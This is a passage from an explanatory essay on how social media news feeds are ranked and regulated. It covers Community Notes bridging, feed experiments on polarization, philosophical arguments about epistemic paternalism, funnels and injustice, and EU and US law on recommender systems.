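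X also reduces the scores of notes with few ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes the effect as the same as starting each note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. A note whose real ratings point to a score of 0.50 therefore needs 36 of them to reach 0.40. This protects X from publishing a note that only a few friends have rated helpful, but it delays publication.

### How well bridging works

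The notes that X publishes seem good. In research that Laprevotte reviews, medical professionals judged 98% of notes about Covid vaccines accurate, and notes reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45% to 62%.

But X publishes only 9% of the notes people propose, and those it publishes appear on average 26 hours after the post. Meta, which has adopted a similar system, reports publishing 6%. By the time a note appears, roughly 80% of the post's engagement has usually happened. If a post would have had 100 reshares and a note halves the last 20, the note prevents only ten.

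Many good notes are still waiting for enough ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had passed all of X's main tests except the helpfulness threshold. A third would have reached it with more ratings like those they already had. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of several notes X has already published. In a test on 857,256 past notes, this rule published 35,945 that X had not, and raters judged them about as helpful as the notes that only X had published. It failed to publish about a quarter of the notes that X had published. For notes that both systems published, the rule typically saved 0.9 hours, a small gain against a delay of 26 hours.

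Notes also do nothing about stories that the feed leaves out. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of how volunteers depend on professional fact-checkers, observes that bridging does not address bias due to omission. If the feed shows no posts about the library, for example, there is no post to attach a note to.

The small overall fall in polarization that Stray and colleagues found is weaker evidence for bridging in feeds than it might seem. Only three of their five alternative feeds used some form of bridging, and those three worked in different ways.

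| Feed | What it did | Change in affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | No significant change |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No significant change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | Fell by 0.042 standard deviations |

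Diverse Approval comes closest to the definition of bridging-based ranking, though a language model predicted whether Republicans and Democrats would approve. All three estimates pointed towards less polarization, but two were statistically insignificant. Each feed had only about 1,300 to 1,400 users, so those two results do not show that the feeds had no effect. The evidence is still better for demoting hostility than for promoting agreement, especially since the re-ranking experiment on X also worked by moving hostile posts.

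Adding news from 95 credible and politically varied sources reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations, about as much as the best bridging feed, but did not significantly increase people's knowledge of the news.

### Whether bridging buries justified minority views

A minority can be right about something that most people do not yet accept. Jim, the Detroit worker who dismissed a true report about police stopping black drivers, would probably have rated a note about it unhelpful. Suppose raters divide mainly by race, and 95% of black raters but only 20% of white raters find such a note helpful. With the same general average of 0.2, the note scores 0.375 and is not shown. A blander note that 65% of each group find helpful scores 0.45 and is shown.

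Defenders of bridging can reply that it protects minorities too. A claim that white raters love and black raters reject would stay hidden even if white raters were a large majority, whereas a simple vote would publish it. But this protection is uneven, because when either side can block a note, readers keep whatever belief they had before, and Jim's was already wrong.

X's version also recognises only one division. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of the positions that Community Notes assigns, reports that X keeps them on a single scale "to avoid overfitting", which means mistaking chance patterns for real ones. X expects to add more scales as its data grow. Until then, a minority spread across both sides has little protection. Suppose a note claims that the library's new website makes up for its closed branches. On both the left and the right, 80% of sighted raters find the note helpful,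 but 5% of all raters are blind people who cannot use the website, and they all object. Approval on each side is still 76%, and the note passes easily.

Organised groups can also exploit bridging. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress notes that others found helpful.

However, engagement ranking is not a safe alternative for minorities. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) shows mathematically that a system allowed some prediction errors can learn the majority's tastes and ignore a minority's. The average error stays small because the errors affect few people.

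Some theorists object to the goal of agreement. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) argues that research on news filters mostly ignores agonism, a strand of democratic theory that treats conflict as a permanent and healthy part of politics. Stray and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say they want to make conflict more constructive, not to "enforce consensus". Moving insults down a feed fits that aim better than hiding whatever one side dislikes.

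The objection is a good reason not to rank an entire feed by bridging. It is weaker against using bridging to choose notes, where a mistake can leave a false correction on someone's post. A feed could also fill most of its places by bridging and reserve some for well-sourced reports from people whom both sides overlook. An editor would then have to choose those people, which brings back the problem of the target.

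### Improving people's beliefs without asking them

Most of these standards would give users news they did not ask for. Critics object to this as epistemic paternalism, which means acting to improve people's beliefs regardless of what they want. They argue that citizens should not be treated as pupils and that a company should not decide what they ought to read. Users may also dislike the result. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, people whose feeds contained added news reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

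The philosophers Clinton Castro, Alan Rubel and Adam Pham argue that some epistemic paternalism is permissible. Their main example is Click-Gap, which Facebook introduced in 2019. It compares a website's traffic from Facebook with its traffic from the whole internet, and moves down posts from sites that depend unusually heavily on Facebook. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. People's beliefs are authentically their own if they would endorse them after careful reflection.
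2. People typically want accurate beliefs, so they would not endorse ones they had picked up from poor material that reached the top of the feed by gaming the ranking.
3. Click-Gap protects users from such material and leaves them free to post and follow whatever they like, so it supports their autonomy.
4. Publishers of poor material lose some of their audience, but their interest in misleading people carries little weight, and they can still promote their work in other ways.
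5. False beliefs, for example about vaccines, can seriously harm people.
6. So everyone affected could reasonably accept Click-Gap.

Step 3 assumes that Click-Gap picks out the right sites, but Click-Gap measures a site's popularity outside Facebook, not its accuracy. If residents set up a careful website about the library cuts and 90% of its visitors come from a neighbourhood Facebook group, Click-Gap may treat it like a fake news site.

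The argument also supports some of this section's standards better than others. Nearly everyone wants to avoid false beliefs about whether the council cut the budget, but it is much less clear that everyone, on reflection, would want a third of their election news to come from the housing estate. A convinced liberal could reject that feed without caring less about the truth. Helberger herself warns that nudging people towards certain news raises hard questions about when education becomes manipulation.

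Castro, Rubel and Pham also defend gentler measures, such as a button that shows a user the opposing side's views. Few people could object to the button, because using it is optional. But the three philosophers admit that many users would ignore it, particularly in an echo chamber.

A common reply to the charge of paternalism is that every ranking already steers people. Park notes that news platforms make editorial, commercial and democratic value judgments when they choose how to rank news. Even a chronological feed favours accounts that post often, and it may not offer the widest range of news. Wang and Chang (2026), in *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems*, simulated how 18,076 Twitter users shared posts from members of Congress. The simulated users shared the widest range of topics when an algorithm chose about 12% of what they saw and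 their network supplied the rest. Once the algorithm chose more than about 35%, the range was narrower than with no algorithm.

The reply shows that a company cannot avoid influencing people by leaving its ranking alone, but not that all influence is equally acceptable. A company that ranks posts to sell advertisements is not paternalistic, because it is not acting for the user's good. A user may prefer it to a company with views about what citizens should think, because users can at least recognise a commercial motive and allow for it.

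The reply would also allow a platform to let users choose between a feed that follows their interests, one that gives the parties equal space and one that features neglected voices, with a plain description of each. This would suit the liberal theory best. Some users would choose a feed without their opponents, as the participants in Milli and colleagues' study in effect did. Many others would never open the settings, so the company would still steer them by picking the default.

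## Who should control and inspect the filter

A company that picks the default feed for millions of people has some influence over what they believe, even if users can change the settings. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about when this influence becomes objectionable and who should limit it.

### Control over one's own beliefs

Epistemic agency is the control people have over how they form and revise their own beliefs. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, argues that AI, including the machine learning behind feeds and search engines, can make this control harder to exercise. He adapts an example from the philosopher Patrick Bondy. Claire grew up in a racist environment and believes that white people are superior. She learns that there is no scientific evidence for this and wants to stop believing it, but three things may get in her way:

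- **Manipulation:** a racist campaigner uses data about her to target her with propaganda.
- **Bubbles:** her feed and search results keep showing her white supremacist views, though nobody intends this.
- **Statistics without causes:** software readily shows her a correlation between skin colour and success in her society, and she takes it as support for her old belief.

Claire is still free to change her mind. Coeckelbergh compares her to a shopper in a supermarket that displays some products more prominently than others. She needs no effort to keep her old belief but a lot to drop it. In earlier work, which Grabina (2023) summarises in *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI*, Coeckelbergh argues that this matters for democracy because voting and public debate assume that citizens have some control over their political beliefs. He expects companies' self-regulation to fail because they profit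 from some of these effects.

A filter could weaken epistemic agency in these ways, but the argument doesn't establish how often or by how much. Filters can also strengthen that agency. Coeckelbergh accepts that the internet makes information easier to find, and a search engine may be how Claire learned that the science was against her. The large feed experiments don't settle the matter, because they measured people's opinions, not how readily people revised them. Researchers could test this by giving people with different feeds the same strong evidence against something they believe and comparing how many change their minds.

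### Epistemic funnels

The legal scholar Erin Miller (2022), in *Media Power Through Epistemic Funnels*, gives a more exact account of the power a filter can have. (She is not the Miller of Miller and Record.) A person is in an epistemic funnel on some topic if they get most of their information about it from one company. Some people enter a funnel out of loyalty to a source. Others do so by accident, such as someone with no interest in politics who opens an app to see friends' pet photos, comes across some political posts, and never looks for more. Miller's argument is roughly as follows:

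1. A has power over B if A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do, by subverting B's agency.
2. Agency includes the ability to form justified beliefs. Hypnotising B would subvert it, but giving B a good argument would not.
3. On an unsettled question, B's belief is justified only if B has heard both sides in very roughly equal proportions, including what each side considers its best evidence.
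4. A company that controls B's funnel can keep B from hearing one side.
5. So if this would change what B believes and does, the company has power over B, even though it threatens nobody.

Miller calls this "skewing power". Step 3 has exceptions, since one historian is enough to find out who was king of France in 1789. But someone judging whether the French Revolution was justified should ask several people who disagree. The objections to equal time still apply to this step, because one side of an unsettled question may have much better arguments. Miller suggests that readers who find the step too demanding could require only that people avoid epistemic bubbles. The argument still works with this weaker premise, because a company that hides important evidence undermines justification on almost any view.

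Users can be subject to this power even though they chose the company. Miller gives the example of a politician who asks an intern to collect only arguments in favour of a bill. The intern has no power over the politician, who asked for a one-sided selection. But if the bill has several versions and the intern secretly leaves out the arguments for all but one, the intern does exercise power. Similarly, people who join a platform to keep up with friends have not chosen how it selects news about the council.

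Users can also leave a funnel whenever they like, since other sources are a few clicks away. Miller compares them to a prisoner who hasn't noticed a key within reach. This is a good reply for users who don't know what they are missing, but it is weaker for those who know their feed is selective and could easily open a newspaper.

On Miller's account, someone exercises power only if they intend to change another person's beliefs or actions. Suppose a feed buries a report on the library cuts because a model predicts few clicks. The voter is as badly informed as if someone had hidden the report on purpose, but the company has not exercised skewing power. The account therefore leaves out much of what engagement ranking does. But a company can have this power without using it. Miller borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a nineteenth-century husband, who had power over his wife even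 if he would never have considered restricting her.

For the same reason, a good record does not constrain a company. One that has always selected news fairly could stop doing so under a new owner. Miller thinks market pressure would prevent only blatant bias, because users rarely notice subtle bias and find it hard to leave. In a 2018 study, Facebook users wanted at least $1,000 on average to give up the platform.

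It is unclear how many people are in funnels. The Reuters Institute found that 12% of people get news only from social media and video networks, but many of them probably use several of these networks. Funnels may be more common for particular subjects, since someone who watches national news on television may still hear about the local council only through one neighbourhood group.

### Whose testimony gets a hearing

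Ranking also affects the people whose posts it hides. Philosophers call wrongs done to people as sources of knowledge "epistemic injustice". An example is disbelieving someone because of prejudice. In *A Perfect Storm for Epistemic Injustice*, Stewart, Cichocki and McLeod (2022) argue that social media algorithms make such wrongs more likely by sorting people into groups that see different information and by targeting them based on stereotypes.

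They imagine Anna, a young mother who likes an entertaining parenting blog on Facebook. Facebook then shows her advertisements for a robot vacuum cleaner and a concealer for tired eyes, followed by more and more similar blogs. Nearly all of them show mothers who are white, straight, thin and well off. Other kinds of motherhood gradually seem odder to her. She hears little from mothers who face poverty or racism, so she is less inclined to believe them when they describe it, and her disbelief keeps her from learning more.

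Ranking and prejudice can combine. Suppose a business association and the residents of a neglected housing estate each publish 100 accurate posts about the council. A voter's feed shows 20 of the association's posts but only 5 of the residents'. Of the posts they see, the voter believes 80% of the association's and, because of prejudice, only 60% of the residents'.

| Situation | Association's posts seen and believed | Residents' posts seen and believed |
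|---|---|---|
| Unequal ranking and prejudice | 16 | 3 |
| Unequal ranking, no prejudice | 16 | 4 |
| Equal ranking and prejudice | 16 | 12 |

With these figures, removing the voter's prejudice would help the residents much less than showing the voter their posts as often as the association's. An education campaign that taught people to listen more fairly could not help with posts they never saw.

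The best evidence that Stewart and colleagues cite concerns removing posts, not ranking them. One study found that software for detecting hate speech was one and a half times as likely to flag tweets as offensive if Black users had written them. Their claim that algorithms sort people into separate worlds has weaker support, because findings on what people see are mixed. They also acknowledge that movements such as Black Lives Matter have used social media to reach the public. Jim, the Detroit worker who relied on his newspaper in the 1980s, might have learned about the police stops from a social media feed.

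### How much of this is new

In *Towards a Critical Social Epistemology of Social Media*, Habgood-Coote criticises what he calls the "epistemic apocalypse" narrative, which holds that recent technology has wrecked the ways people used to acquire knowledge and that the remedy is to restore them as far as possible. He thinks it repeats the mistakes of the 1990s optimists who expected the internet to renew democracy, because both treat technology as the main cause of social change. He also objects that it treats the past as a golden age, and his counterexamples include the AIDS crisis, resistance to climate science, and the myth that colonised lands had been empty.

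Gagrčin and Moe (2024), in *Defending Democracy*, reach a related conclusion from recent democratic theory. They think digital media contribute to democracy's problems, but trace the main cause to social inequality and the spread of market thinking into public life. In one of their examples, which involves no algorithm, people often dismissed women's complaints about unwanted advances as hysteria before the concept of sexual harassment became widely known. Inequality also affects how much time people have to follow politics, which matters for any remedy that relies on users to do more checking.

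These criticisms undermine the claim that filters created citizens' ignorance. They are a weaker argument for leaving filters alone, because a filter can make an old problem worse and may be easier to change than an unequal society. Habgood-Coote himself wants to redesign social media. His point mainly implies that reformers should compare a feed with the newspapers and conversations people would actually have without it. A reform that merely restored the press of the 1980s would leave Jim as ignorant as he was.

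### Published explanations and code

Trust in a filter is warranted only if it depends on how good the filter is. A remedy therefore gives citizens better reasons for trust only if they would learn something different from it if the filter were worse.

The European Union has gone furthest in writing such remedies into law. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) has special rules for very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Five of its articles are directly relevant to news filters.

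| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 27 | Platforms must explain the main factors in their ranking and make any choice between rankings easy to find |
| 34 | Very large services must assess serious risks from their systems, including risks to public debate and elections |
| 35 | They must take reasonable and effective measures to reduce those risks |
| 38 | They must offer at least one version of each ranking that does not use profiling |
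| 40 | They must give regulators and approved researchers access to data |

Users can learn from an Article 27 explanation what the company is trying to do, which is useful because a ranking can serve many purposes. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, compare independent advice with fifteen other objectives that might guide a platform's recommendations, some commercial and others concerned with influence or welfare. For example, a user who learns that a feed favours posts likely to draw replies has reason to expect arguments near the top.

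But users cannot learn from the explanation how much they are missing. Two people's feeds can use the same weights, yet one may include 80% of important local stories and the other 40%, because the model makes different predictions about the two users. A company would publish the same explanation for both feeds, so neither user could tell from it which feed they have.

Publishing the code reveals more, but mostly to experts, who can check whether it matches the company's description and look for rules that favour the owner. To work out how the code affects the news people see, they need the data and models it runs on, and X's 2025 release left out many of these. They also need some assurance that the company runs the code it has published. Publication can also help people who want to push misleading posts up the feed, since they can study the code too.

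The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, normally requires a very large platform to give a recognised news outlet its reasons and 24 hours to reply before suspending or restricting the visibility of the outlet's content for breaking the platform's terms. This could stop a platform from quietly suppressing a newspaper, but it does not help when a library story ranks low because a model predicts few clicks, since nobody has accused the newspaper of breaking any terms. The act also recognises the public's interest in a range of independent news, but does not set a diversity standard for feeds.

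### User choice and the Amsterdam ruling

Article 38 lets users of the largest services avoid profiling, but a company can make the option hard to find or keep. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court over this shortly before the Dutch election of 29 October 2025. Facebook and Instagram had chronological feeds, but they switched users who picked one back to the profiled feed after those users closed the app or moved to another section.

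The District Court of Amsterdam ruled against Meta on 2 October. According to Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*, the court found that making people repeat their choice caused "choice fatigue" and violated the DSA's ban on manipulative design. It gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent for Dutch users or face a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The court also addressed how easy the option was to find. Golunova calls this part of the ruling a recommendation, while Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, calls it an order.

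Meta had argued that any measures should last only until the election, and that it would need six to twelve months to make the changes. As Fabbri points out, accepting both arguments would have meant Meta never had to change anything. Meta later got an extension to 31 December and changed its apps on 6 January 2026, about ten weeks after the election. Around 4% of users still had the old design in mid-March.

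On 10 March, in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the ruling and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. By then Meta was contesting only procedural points, such as whether the case had been urgent. In May, Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law but will not re-examine the facts. The order covers only the Netherlands, though it could influence how courts elsewhere read the DSA.

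Even when a court order is clear, someone has to check whether the company complies. In *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), Bits of Freedom reports that its staff had used Meta's platforms more in the preceding months than ever before, to check whether Meta was complying.

Users have better reason to trust a chronological feed in one respect, because they can understand its rule. Suppose the accounts a user follows publish 400 posts a day and the user reads the newest 100. If a local paper's report on the library is equally likely to be anywhere among the 400, the user has a 25% chance of seeing it. A user who was 50% confident of a library cut and saw no report should then be about 43% confident. A ranked feed might show the report 40% of the time, but a user who wrongly assumed the chance was 95% would drop to about 5% confidence instead of the correct 37.5%. Users can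 therefore make a smaller mistake with the feed that has worse coverage, provided they know how poor the coverage is.

Article 38 does not guarantee this advantage, because a ranking without profiling need not be chronological. A list of the most popular posts would also qualify, and a user could not easily tell what it left out. Choosing a new feed also doesn't undo the old feed's effects. When Gauthier and colleagues had some people on X switch ranking on and others switch it off, switching it on caused a political shift, but switching it off did not reverse that shift.

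Fabbri asks whether people will use the control they have gained. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, did not know either, and in August 2025 it invited bids for research on how often users change their recommendation settings.

### Inspection by independent researchers

Researchers with access to a platform's data can measure effects of the filter that users cannot see from an explanation or a settings menu. They could take a list of important local stories and count how many reached each group of users, and check whether some groups' posts reached fewer people than posts of similar quality from other groups. Under Article 40, researchers approved by a national regulator can request unpublished data to study serious risks. They must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. The detailed rules for these requests have applied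 since October 2025.

User choice can also help researchers. Experiments like Gauthier and colleagues' would be possible on other platforms if users could choose their feed and the choice lasted, since a feed that kept resetting itself would spoil the experiment.

The Commission has begun to enforce researchers' rights. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for the same reason.

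Most of the Commission's recent findings on recommendations concern health. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, it objects that the more users interact with videos about sadness or body image, the more such videos TikTok recommends. According to Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026), the Commission thinks TikTok failed to properly assess and reduce this risk, as Articles 34 and 35 respectively require. TikTok disputes the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), and could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if the Commission confirms them. The Commission had already made preliminary findings about addictive design against TikTok in February and against Meta in July.

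None of these findings is about whether users learn what they need to know as citizens. The DSA does allow such cases, since Article 34 covers elections and public debate. In December 2024, after Romania annulled a presidential vote, the Commission opened an investigation into how TikTok had handled election risks. But harm from a missing story is harder to demonstrate than harm from a stream of weight-loss videos, because a regulator would first have to decide which stories the feed should have shown.

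Most citizens cannot read an audit of a ranking system, any more than Hardwig's layperson could check a particle physics paper, so they have to rely on the auditor. Suppose half of all feeds have good coverage. A careful auditor passes 95% of the good feeds and 10% of the poor ones, while an auditor who wants to please the company passes every feed.

| What the citizen thinks of the auditor | Confidence in the feed after a pass | Confidence in the feed after a fail |
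|---|---|---|
| Certainly careful | 90% | 5% |
| 30% likely to pass every feed | 72% | 5% |
| Certain to pass every feed | 50% | Never happens |

Doubts about an auditor's independence make a passing report less reassuring, but a failing report counts just as much against the filter, because an auditor who wanted to please the company would not have issued it. Citizens can therefore learn more from a friendly auditor when the report is bad.

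Goldman's advice on choosing between experts also applies to auditors, and a good first step is to check their interests. The DSA requires very large platforms to pay for their own yearly audits, and the companies write their own risk assessments. Independent researchers have less reason to please the platforms. It also helps if several teams can examine the same platform, as when Bagchi and colleagues re-examined the 2020 Meta experiments.

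An audit that reports only averages does not tell citizens how good their own feeds are, and any audit can go out of date when the company changes its ranking. Regular inspection is more valuable than a single report because it can detect such changes and act as a constraint in Miller's sense. If a company expects inspectors to catch it skewing the news and regulators to fine it, it has a reason not to do so, even under a new owner.

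Citizens might then reason that if their feed were badly skewed, an inspector would have noticed and they would have heard about it. This is Goldberg's inference from silence again, and it depends on the inspector's report reaching them. Someone who gets all their news from one feed would have to rely on that feed to show them the report.

### The free-speech objection

Many Americans would object that governments should not regulate how a company ranks speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from telling a newspaper what to print, and a feed may deserve the same protection.

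The Supreme Court accepted part of this argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about laws in Texas and Florida that limited how platforms could moderate posts. It sent the case back to the lower courts, but a majority held that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own standards to what appears in a feed. The majority left open whether this also applies to algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. When a feed ranks posts purely by engagement, nobody at the company has made an editorial judgment about them, so it might have a weaker claim to protection than a feed designed to promote civil debate or a range of views.

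The objection doesn't depend on American law. A government that could decide how platforms rank political news would have skewing power over far more people than any single company does. Miller, who wants to limit companies' power, doubts that many politicians sincerely want citizens to hear both sides, and notes that partisans generally want to suppress speech they dislike. For example, a council that had cut the library's budget would have an obvious reason to call reports of the cut divisive.

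This is a strong objection to laws that specify which views a feed must promote. It also has some force against Article 35, because "risks to public debate" is vague and a cautious company might demote lawful posts to avoid a fine. It is much weaker against Articles 38 and 40, because letting users switch off profiling or researchers measure what a feed shows doesn't require the company to favour anyone's opinion.

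Even requiring platforms to explain their filters can raise First Amendment problems in the United States. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that parts of a California law were probably unconstitutional because they made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court was concerned that the state was forcing companies to speak on controversial subjects. A requirement to publish ranking weights might be easier to defend, since the weights are facts about a product, but a company could still argue that explaining its editorial choices is speech.

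The Amsterdam court also appealed to freedom of information, but on behalf of users. It held that their freedom to choose a recommendation system is fundamental to how they gather information, especially before an election. These users wanted their choices protected from the company, whereas in the American cases the company was defending its own choices against the state.

The disagreement has also affected enforcement in Europe. Fabbri reports that the Commission has been cautious about parts of the DSA while the Trump administration has pressed the EU over its digital rules, though he doubts this fully explains the lack of guidance on recommendation systems. In the United States, inspection depends more on companies' cooperation and on methods researchers can use without it, such as recruiting users to share their feeds through a browser extension.
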